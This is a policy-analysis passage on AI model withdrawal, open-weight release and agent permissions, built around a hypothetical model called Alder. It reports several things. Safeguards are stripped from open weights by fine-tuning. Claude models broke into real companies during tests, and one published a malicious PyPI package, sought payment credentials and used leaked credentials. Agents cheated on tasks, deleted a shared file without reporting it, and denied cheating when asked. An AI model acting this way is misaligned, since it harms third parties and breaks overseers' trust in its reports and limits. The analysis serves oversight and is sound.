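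Gallup found more loneliness among people who used AI as a friend. The researchers could not tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained both. Spark & Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer* describes a different study of teenagers, in which the group that didn't use AI was the most isolated. That group also had the lowest socioeconomic status, which may explain part of the difference.

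These surveys measure use rather than dependence, and many users could probably change models without much distress. About 93% of Gallup's respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, and in most countries people were more likely to give their AI companionship a medium rating than a high or low one. To measure dependence, researchers would have to follow people before and after a model's withdrawal.

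### Software built on one provider

A firm may not know that it depends on a model. Digital Matters warns that website plugins may run on GPT-4o mini, which leaves the API on the same day as GPT-4o. A shopkeeper who uses such a plugin to write product descriptions may learn of the dependence only when the plugin stops working.

Firms that have fine-tuned a model can lose more when it is withdrawn. OpenAI scheduled seventeen models, including customers' fine-tuned versions, for shutdown on 23 October 2026, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026). Customers cannot take these versions elsewhere, and from 6 January 2027 they cannot start new fine-tuning on OpenAI's self-serve platform. A firm that wants a tuned replacement there has to make it before then.

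In March 2026 OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would close the API for its Sora video models. It recommended no replacement, so customers had to find another supplier or do without. For other retirements, OpenAI makes exceptions for organisations that cannot move in time. Its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers a limited transition period to workplaces whose workflows rely on an older model.

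Such notices show how a firm can become dependent on a model, but not how many firms would be in serious trouble if one were suddenly withdrawn. Switching costs also depend on the provider. Wu cites a 2002 study of online brokers that found switching costs differed greatly between firms, which suggests that providers can make leaving easier if they choose to or a regulator requires it.

A government department may also have to run a new tender and a new security review before it can change supplier. Some of its services, such as dispatching ambulances or paying benefits, cannot stop in the meantime. The AI Kill Switch Act's requirement to consider such disruption is sensible, but it would make a model harder to switch off as more essential services adopted the model.

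### Dependence on one model and on AI in general

Most of these withdrawals were bearable because users had other models to turn to. When GPT-4o left ChatGPT, users' conversations continued on newer models, and Fable 5's users had other models while it was suspended. But several models can share a fault, for instance because their developers trained them in similar ways. If regulators had to suspend every model with a certain level of hacking skill, users would lose their model and most of its substitutes at the same time.

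Retirements can also concentrate dependence on fewer models. OpenAI recommends a version of GPT-5.6 as the substitute for eleven of the twelve entries in its main list of October shutdowns. Customers who followed that advice moved from many models to one family, so a serious fault in GPT-5.6 could affect them all.

Dependence on AI in general resembles Collingridge's example of the car. A suburb without buses cannot give up cars, even though a driver there can replace a Ford with a Toyota in an afternoon. Similarly, the hospitals could probably move their rotas from Alder to a rival model within weeks. If they had to stop using such models altogether, they would need human planners, and experienced ones may be scarce if every hospital has stopped training them.

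If the newest models were withdrawn, many users could return to last year's models, provided somebody still ran them. That would be far less disruptive than giving up AI altogether.

### Does dependence show that a model is good for people?

People can depend on a model because it works, as they depend on electricity and insulin. Some posts in Lai's collection credited GPT-4o with relief from anxiety and depression, and firms usually build their business on a model because it is useful. Withdrawal is therefore itself a harm, which anyone who orders it should take into account.

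But losing a model can become more painful even if its benefits don't grow. Alder saves the hospitals about as many hours in April as it did in December, but losing it would be much worse in April because two planners have left. Users' attachment to a model is also an unreliable measure of its benefits. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 pleased the people who first tried it. Plaintiffs in the lawsuits allege that GPT-4o's affirming manner, which other users found comforting, caused serious harm.

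A regulator should count the benefit lost by withdrawing a model separately from the expense and disruption of switching to a replacement, because preparation can make switching easier. When a danger is mild or develops slowly, a difficult switch is a good reason to withdraw the model gradually. When the danger is severe, a regulator may have to accept the disruption.

### Keeping withdrawal possible

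Notice periods work well for routine retirements but badly for emergencies. If Tarnbeck announced that it would withdraw a dangerous Alder in six months, attackers would have six months to use it. Tarnbeck's contracts therefore need a safety exception like OpenAI's, with no penalty for suspending a model immediately in good faith.

In an emergency, customers need a fallback that they have already tested. Earlier, an 18-day suspension seemed worthwhile if more than about one alarm in eighty was real, but that calculation ignored disruption to customers. If disruption adds a loss of 5 units, the suspension causes a total loss of 5.5 and prevents a loss of 40 when the alarm is real, so the threshold rises to about one alarm in seven. A fallback that cut the disruption to half a unit would lower the threshold to one in forty, and Tarnbeck could then act on much weaker evidence. The fallback should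 come from another developer, or at least be a model that is unlikely to share the fault.

Portability would let users take their conversations, instructions and fine-tuning data to another provider in a usable form. Lai recommends planning for the end of AI companionship, with archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. Lai's proposal builds on Jaime Banks's idea of "designing for exit". Banks studied the closure of the companion app Soulmate, after which some users tried to recreate their companions on another service. Portability won't satisfy someone who thinks Rui exists only in GPT-4o. It could also reproduce the behaviour that made a model unsafe, so it suits commercial retirements better than withdrawals for manipulative behaviour.

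Limiting critical uses would prevent some of the dependence. OpenAI already advises customers not to use preview models for business-critical work unless they can migrate at short notice. A regulator could go further and allow hospitals, emergency services and payment systems to rely on a hosted model only if they had recently shown that they could manage without it. This would be expensive, since staff would have to practise work that the model normally does, and some small hospitals might give up a useful tool. The requirement makes sense where an interruption could kill people, but not for uses such as writing product descriptions.

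Such a test would also help if a whole class of models had to be withdrawn, because it would keep a manual alternative usable. For the hospitals that use Alder, the easiest time to require it was December, when all three planners were still there.

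## Is publishing the weights the step that needs the most precaution?

If Tarnbeck published Alder's weights, the twelve hospitals that plan their rotas with it could run their own copy, which Tarnbeck could never switch off. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists a dependable base that no provider can change or retire among the benefits of open weights. But Tarnbeck would also be unable to change or switch off a copy that someone was using to break into the hospitals' networks.

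By publishing the weights, Tarnbeck gives up five kinds of control at once.

| Control | While Tarnbeck hosts Alder | After Tarnbeck publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Tarnbeck can withdraw the model within hours | Copies work for as long as anyone keeps them |
| Monitoring | Tarnbeck can see requests and answers | Tarnbeck sees nothing that happens on other people's computers |
| Account bans | Tarnbeck can shut out a known attacker | Nobody with a copy needs an account |
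| Compulsory updates | One repair reaches every user | Each user decides whether to install it |
| Lasting safeguards | Filters and refusals stay in place | Users can delete the filters and train the refusals away |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. When a GPT-4o update turned out to be too flattering, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone.

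UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that after publication a developer can at most slow the model's spread and speed up its replacement. Neither measure stops an attacker who prefers the old version from using it.

### How hard is it to remove the safeguards?

Anyone who runs the model can leave out its filters, which are separate programs, but refusals are part of the weights and take some work to remove. In August 2025 UK AISI reported that people could undo existing defences against harmful fine-tuning in minutes, using a few dozen training examples. *Automated draft from LLL*, a machine-written newsletter, summarises a later evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. In that evaluation, one tester spent about ten hours and less than $500 on computing to cut the model's refusals from 100% to 5% while keeping its core abilities.

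The most systematic evidence is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. It tried 40 settings for each combination of model and tampering, as a determined attacker might, and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than a tenth. This limit excluded models that agreed to everything but were too damaged to help anyone. *TamperBench* scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. All 21 models reached at least 0.74.

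Five of the 21 were versions of a Llama model that other researchers had hardened against attack. The most effective defence lowered the worst score by only 0.12. It also reduced the model's knowledge score from about 45% to 18% before any attack, partly because the model stopped answering in the requested format. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published defences to three models themselves. One carefully tuned defence cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attack, but the full-strength attack brought it back above 0.8.

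Such defences may therefore stop careless or half-hearted tampering. Most of the study's models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, far below the size of a frontier model, but preliminary tests on models with 32 billion and 70 billion gave scores of 0.86 and 0.93. The study tested only defences that make a model refuse, not models that had never learned the dangerous material.

An attacker doesn't even have to remove a model's safeguards himself. In CTC Sentinel (2026), Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, describes a trial in which 27 models responded to nearly 2,500 requests for help with terrorism. Two of them were versions of open-weight models with the safeguards removed, which third parties had put on ordinary download sites. These two complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Among models with their safeguards intact, Hadley did not find that closed ones were generally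 safer than open ones, so the difference appears once somebody alters the model.

Suppose 300,000 people download Alder, and one in 100,000 would strip its safeguards and share the result. The chance that at least one person does so is about 95%. A safeguard on a published model therefore has to withstand the most capable person who wants to remove it, and making removal harder for the average user achieves much less.

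A model's size gives some protection, since few people have the hardware to run one as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Hadley calls this a logistics barrier, because a company in a permissive country could host a stripped version and sell access to anyone.

Hadley wants developers to try to remove their own safeguards before publishing, and to report what happened. He knows of no major open-weight release that came with such a test. That may be too harsh, because OpenAI published research in August 2025 in which its staff adapted open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse to see how dangerous they could become. But his request is reasonable, because if people can remove Alder's safeguards in a weekend, Tarnbeck has to judge the model without them.

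### Why open release may need lower triggers

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a procedure. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models, developed the framework together. It calls open release "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take back weights it has already released.

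Many safety policies set triggers, which are levels of risk or capability at which a developer has to add protection or stop. Tse and colleagues argue that these should be more conservative for open models, and give four factors to consider:

- where and how people will use the model
- who might cause harm with it
- what dangerous abilities someone could get out of it
- how well society could withstand the harm

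Publishing the weights makes the first two factors worse even if the model stays the same. A provider that hosts a model can choose who uses it, while publication gives it to hobbyists, professional teams and well-funded groups at once. An ability that is tolerable behind a provider's controls may therefore be too dangerous to publish. The third factor also changes, because the developer should measure what a well-resourced team could achieve by fine-tuning the model.

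The fourth factor can favour publication, since open models also help defenders. The same model might be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable next year, once software companies have fixed the flaws it can find. Tse and colleagues recommend judging the four factors together rather than testing each separately. That is sensible because the factors interact, but a developer that wants to publish could easily convince itself that the overall judgement supports doing so.

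The framework's list of risks covers misuse and accidents but leaves out loss of control, in which a model escapes human direction. Tse and colleagues exclude it because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than closed release does, and they would add it if such evidence appeared.

This argument has some merit. The best-documented break-ins by AI agents, including the one at Hugging Face, involved closed models, and a model can escape from its developer without anyone publishing it. But precaution means acting before the evidence is complete, and evidence about published models may come slowly because developers can't see what downloaded copies do. If a hosted Alder began to act against its users' wishes, Tarnbeck could stop every copy under its control, but nobody could stop every copy of a published Alder. The framework partly makes up for the omission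 by keeping loss of control among its "red lines", the outcomes that should lead a developer to suspend a release.

### The case for openness

Ben Brooks argues against this kind of precaution in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Brooks saw OpenAI and Meta converging on publishing weaker models and keeping their best ones behind paywalls. If frontier AI becomes essential, Brooks argues, everyone else will have to rent it from a handful of companies, an arrangement the article calls "digital feudalism".

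Brooks accepts that an open model is easier to misuse than one behind a provider's controls and may be impossible to withdraw, but objects to restricting a useful technology on weak evidence. Brooks thinks governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if its risk is unacceptable and less burdensome measures wouldn't reduce it enough. Such measures exist because others besides the developer can prevent harm. For example, a company that sells synthetic DNA can check its customers, and a bank can block a fraudulent payment.

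Brooks also argues that seemingly neutral rules favour closed models. A licensing or liability rule may require developers to control how people use their models, which a developer can do if it hosts the model but not if it publishes the weights.

Brooks has practical benefits in mind. A hospital can examine an open model before relying on it, adapt it to its own patients and keep their records on its own machines. By August 2025 developers had shared over 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama.

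In July 2026 much of the American technology industry came out in support of open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent government restrictions, and thinks it is reasonable to worry about them after the withdrawal of Fable 5.

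The letter concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are published, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It responds that closed models are not inherently safe either. They can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and if everyone depends on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure. It also argues that open models let many people look for faults and develop safeguards, and give defenders access to abilities like those attackers have.

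Some evidence supports both claims. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off OpenAI's agents when they broke into its systems, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Anzen Research, a small auditing group, examined Kimi K3 and published its full records. It found that K3 almost always recognised when it was being tested, and that some apparent refusals came from a hosting company's filter rather than the model. A developer could give selected researchers similar access without publishing the weights, but it would then choose its own examiners.

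### Anthropic's reply and the money on both sides

Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic did not sign the letter, replied on its website three days later. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous abilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

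Amodei wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He disputes the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He thinks tests should settle such questions, and that they would have to be global, including China, to work.

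Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia, which signed the letter, sells chips to companies that run models. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and many smaller signatories build products on weights that others have published. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Google and OpenAI also signed, though they mostly offer closed models. Anthropic sells closed models and could lose customers to cheaper open ones. In UK AISI's tests, for example, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models and $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2. Amodei denies that his goal is to protect Anthropic's business. These interests are a reason to check each side's factual claims, but they don't show which side is right.

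The two positions are closer than the publicity suggests. Neither side wants to ban open weights as a category, and Brooks would accept compulsory outside testing before release if it proved necessary. They disagree about what to do when the evidence is incomplete. The letter proposes protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which could mean waiting until a model has hurt someone. That works for a hosted model with a minor fault, but published weights can't be recalled once the harm has been demonstrated.

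Amodei's proposal also leaves open the difficult question of which test results should prevent a release. A testing rule achieves very little unless it forbids publishing a model that fails its tests and can't be made safe, so supporters of testing should say what those results are.

### Marginal risk

When critics object to publishing a model, its developer often replies that criminals could already do the same things with other tools. This is an argument about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools allow.

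Suppose criminals would cause 100 units of damage a year with the tools they have now, and 112 if Tarnbeck published Alder. The marginal harm of publishing is then 12 units a year. If an equally capable model is already public, criminals are already causing 112 units, and publishing Alder adds almost nothing. If a rival will publish such a model in five months whatever Tarnbeck does, publishing Alder today adds only the extra damage done in those five months, about 5 units.

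Alder has to be compared with something an attacker can use freely. A closed model may be just as capable, but its provider can monitor requests and ban accounts, so the existence of a closed model is a weaker excuse for publishing Alder than the existence of equally capable public weights.

### What did the release of Kimi K3 change?

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model in mid-July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 scored close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks. K3 was not as close to them at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published four days before the weights, compared K3 with the best earlier open model and with the most capable American models.

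| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Tasks in which the model gained full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-protected company.

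The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do, to measure the models' full ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so an attacker would gain little by removing them for this kind of misuse.

K3 was clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.2, so its release added some risk, though far less than publishing one of the leading closed models would have. K3's release also changed the decision for every later developer. If a stripped Alder is no better at hacking than K3, publishing it adds little hacking risk, and keeping it private mostly deprives honest users. If Alder can take full control of targets that K3 could not, K3's release doesn't justify publishing it. The assessment covered only cyber abilities, so it doesn't justify publishing a model that is unusually good at biology either.

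In UK AISI's wider tests, recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months. UK AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare. It warns that the result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

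### Where marginal risk misleads

The argument works for one release at a time, but small additions accumulate. If each of ten successive open models raises the damage criminals can do by 5% over the one before, the total increase is 63%, even though every developer can call its own contribution minor. Tse and colleagues recommend regular reviews of this cumulative effect.

Developers can also use each other as an excuse. Five companies may each publish their weights because they expect the other four to. Each is right that its own release makes little difference, but if all five had agreed to wait, defenders would have had more time. One cautious company usually can't deal with this problem, but a government or an industry agreement can.

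Tse and colleagues propose the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit for a model ahead of the closed frontier, and lighter checks for one well behind it. But the frontier keeps moving. A model that could disable a hospital's computers might be well behind the frontier a year later, and so get lighter checks, though the hospital may be no better protected. The framework's red lines are therefore important, because they describe unacceptable outcomes and do not change when better models appear.

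### Hosting first and publishing later

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, citing dual-use risks. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and opened the API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

Moonshot also hosted K3 before publishing the weights, but only for about eleven days, and it had announced the release date in advance. The K3 assessment says that Moonshot's hosting limited testers to a selective set of cyber tests. If they had found something alarming, Moonshot would have had four days to respond between the public report and its deadline. Moonshot also had a commercial reason to hurry. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, demand exceeded its computing capacity, and it stopped accepting new subscriptions within three days.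 Publishing the weights allows other companies to serve some of those customers.

A hosting period is a precaution only if its results can change the decision to publish. Even then, it mainly shows how the model behaves with its safeguards in place, so Tarnbeck also needs to test a version with them removed.

The more valuable benefit is that defenders get time to prepare. Alder can do less damage after publication if security firms have already repaired the flaws it finds. This works only for software that somebody maintains, and new programs bring new flaws.

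### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If the weights don't contain a dangerous ability, removing the model's refusals won't give it that ability. In research by UK AISI, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering harmful material out of the training data was over ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training, and it did not significantly reduce performance.

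Casper and colleagues, however, cite a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering, and less well for narrow topics or simple tendencies such as rudeness. It may also fail when a harmful ability is closely tied to a useful one, as with Alder's skill at finding software flaws. Even a successful filter doesn't prevent a model from using dangerous documents that someone gives it later.

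*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible method, which Amodei mentions as promising. The researchers, who come from AE Studio, Anthropic and elsewhere, add small modules to the network and route much of what it learns about a sensitive subject, such as virology, into one of them. The developer can then remove that module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for vetted users. One training run produced five versions of a model, at a fifth of the cost of training five filtered models separately.

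The removed abilities were about as hard to restore by fine-tuning as they were in filtered models. But the testers retrained each model on only about half a million tokens (fragments of words) per subject, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the removed abilities. The largest model had 5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is more than 500 times as big. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) has the related aim of preparing a model before release to resist learning a forbidden subject afterwards.

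Filtering and modular training both have to be in place when pre-training starts. If Tarnbeck wants to publish Alder one summer, it has to prepare in January of the previous year. A developer that starts to think about open release only when the model is finished can no longer use its most durable safeguard.

### Tiers of access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range of release options between fully closed and fully open. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose in *Beyond the Binary* that a model's openness should depend on how safe its developer has shown it to be. Tse and colleagues similarly sort models into three zones. Green models can be released with open weights, yellow ones need restricted or staged access, and red ones stay unpublished.

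Restricted access can preserve much of the benefit. Tarnbeck could let university researchers study Alder's weights on its own secure computers, or let the hospitals download a copy under contract. The second option is riskier, because anyone who holds the weights can leak them, as happened with the first Llama model. A contract must also be enforced. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open models although the licence forbade it.

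### Acting through download sites and cloud companies

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes that open models go through the same safety reviews as closed ones. American practice apparently exempts them. The government would ban models that failed and enforce the ban through download sites such as Hugging Face and the cloud companies whose servers people rent to run large models.

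One objection is that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless if anyone can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove closed models' safeguards, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. A better answer is that reviewers can remove the safeguards themselves and test the model without them.

The other objection is that a ban cannot work, because weights spread around the world within minutes and only law-abiding companies would obey. MacCarthy compares this with the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding, and argues that a ban would at least push dangerous models out of ordinary use. The comparison is imperfect because copying a file is much easier than making a gun. But running the largest models takes many expensive chips, and a cloud company can ask a customer what it plans to run on them. Hadley also wants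 companies that run models for others to check customers who use stripped models at scale.

For small models this leverage is weaker, since people can run them at home and share them privately. Download sites like Hugging Face can also struggle to identify and remove models that violate their policies, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. MacCarthy accepts that American law cannot easily reach servers and companies abroad, and suggests cooperation with China on narrow dangers such as biological weapons.

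A ban would also deny the model to defenders who obey the law, so it makes most sense before the weights are public, when it can prevent the first download. After that, it can only slow the spread, and honest users bear most of the burden.

### What depends on the model's abilities

Because publishing weights is permanent, developers have a strong reason to check the model beforehand, including the most dangerous version that someone could make from the weights. Permanence also explains why hosting came out ahead in the two-period example, since a developer hosting the model could still act on bad news. But every open-weight release is permanent, including the thousands of small models that are probably harmless, so permanence alone is not enough to decide how much precaution a particular model needs.

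Whether publishing the weights needs the most precaution depends on what the model would let people do that they can't already do. Publishing a model no more dangerous than Kimi K3 may need less precaution than letting a much stronger private model edit the code that trains its successor. If a model is far more capable in hacking or biology than any public model, publishing it needs more precaution than any other form of release, because the developer can't correct a mistake afterward.

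Tarnbeck should therefore publish Alder only if skilled testers with ample computing power find that a stripped copy is little more dangerous than the models anyone can already download. Otherwise, it should keep the weights. Planning nurses' shifts doesn't require a model that can break into networks, so Tarnbeck could publish a smaller one for the hospitals.

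## Should giving a model tools and permissions be a separate checkpoint?

When Alder drafts a rota for the hospitals, a planner reads it before any nurse sees it and can correct it if the night shift is short-staffed. Suppose the hospital group then connects Alder to its staffing system, so that Alder can change shifts, text nurses and book agency staff on the group's account. The weights are the same, but Alder's mistakes now reach the wards without anyone checking them first.

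The risk from a model depends on its tools as well as its weights. A model that only produces text can explain how attackers guess weak passwords, but someone else has to do the guessing. A coding agent with internet access can try passwords on thousands of computers itself, or send a company's private files to the wrong place. An agent that can spend money or change systems that customers and staff are using can do serious harm through an ordinary mistake.

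A permission is a technical right to do something, such as read a folder, send an email or make a payment. Least privilege is the rule of giving a person or program only the permissions a task requires, and only while the task lasts. Human approval means software holds an action until a person has reviewed it and agreed.

The earlier stages differ mainly in who can use the model. Permissions determine what the model can affect, and someone can widen them at any stage without training or launching anything. The best evidence that permissions need their own check comes from a series of break-ins during tests in 2026.

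### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three real organisations. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. In September, Anthropic's alignment assessment reported a fourth incident that the review had missed.

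Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, which built the exercises, had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the models did have internet access. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic gives its public products.

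Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target but found a real company with the same name. It attacked that company in four runs, and the damage included stolen passwords, copied user data and deleted records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the system was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

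Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It read that employees of its fictional target would install a certain package from PyPI, the public site that distributes most Python software. No such package existed, so Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious one under that name. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get one. It tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. PyPI removed the package within about an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's live database.

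Mythos 5 had internet access by mistake, and that was enough for it to try to spend money, open accounts and publish software, though nobody had given it permission to do any of these. A check that lists only the permissions someone meant to grant would have missed the internet access.

### Was it a containment failure or the model's fault?

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had been told that everything around them was simulated. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, McKerchar also treats the break-ins as containment failures that ordinary security practice could have prevented.

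Anthropic revised its view in September. It still thinks proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but it also found two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when that could cause harm.

The evidence against Mythos 5 is fairly strong. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly made that judgment in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The model remarked that the target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it was about as likely to go ahead as before. Only telling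 it unambiguously that it was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

In an experiment more relevant to permissions, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after reading it. An instruction in a prompt is therefore a poor substitute for a technical limit, because a blocked connection stays blocked however many turns the agent takes.

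In a simulated version of the exercise, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. It also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

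### Why a check at public release would have come too late

Other developers have had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Meta and Google both confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems.

Models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, according to Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 live internet access, and that it then took a series of unauthorised actions.

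These incidents have different remedies. Anthropic and Irregular needed to check that the internet connection was closed. The UK testers needed narrower permissions, such as a list of the few sites the model could reach. At OpenAI, the models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw, so a list of permissions would have made little difference without stronger isolation and live monitoring.

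All these break-ins happened during tests, which are themselves a precaution. A developer can't find out how well a model hacks without giving it hacking tools, so the check on permissions has to come before the test.

Testers can avoid some of the danger by simulating the tools, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a similar test of GPT-6 Astra before its release. Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The testers had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks. A model may behave differently if it recognises the simulation, but a bad result is still a good reason not to grant the real permission.

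### How often do agents cheat?

Most agents never take a hacking test, so their behaviour on ordinary tasks also matters. The AI security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat at such tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary.

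InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven of 20 places, and that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
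| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but the small differences near the top mean less. With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, so a single scenario could account for most of the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops developers from training on them but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios resemble real work.

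Even at the lowest rate, 0.8% of tasks, an agent has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks, assuming the tasks are independent. The consequences depend on its permissions. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion. It could not have made that mistake if it had been able to delete only its own team's files.

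An agent's own account of what it did can't replace records of its actions. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five models in a British test of hacking tasks did not admit to cheating when asked.

### A checkpoint for a database agent

Suppose a furniture retailer wants Alder to look after its customer database. The quickest way is to give Alder an administrator's password, which would let it do anything. Under a checkpoint, the retailer would instead list the actions the job involves and check whether a mistake in each one could be undone.

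| Action | Can the retailer undo a mistake? | Rule for the first month |
|---|---|---|
| Read customer records | Not if the data leaves the company | Allowed, with payment details hidden and no internet access |
| Correct an address | Yes, from the log of changes | Allowed |
| Merge duplicate accounts | Yes, while it keeps the originals | Allowed, up to 100 a day |
| Reorganise the database | Yes, from a backup, after some hours offline | Approval, after a trial on a copy |
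| Delete records permanently | No | Approval |
| Email customers | No | Approval |
| Change the backups, the logs or its own permissions | No, and this could make other mistakes permanent | Not granted |

Some answers in the middle column depend on how the retailer runs its systems. If "delete" moves a record to a holding area for 30 days, the retailer can reverse a mistaken deletion, so only the final erasure needs approval in advance. But the retailer has to notice the mistake within those 30 days, just as withdrawing a hosted model helps only if the provider detects the harm in time.

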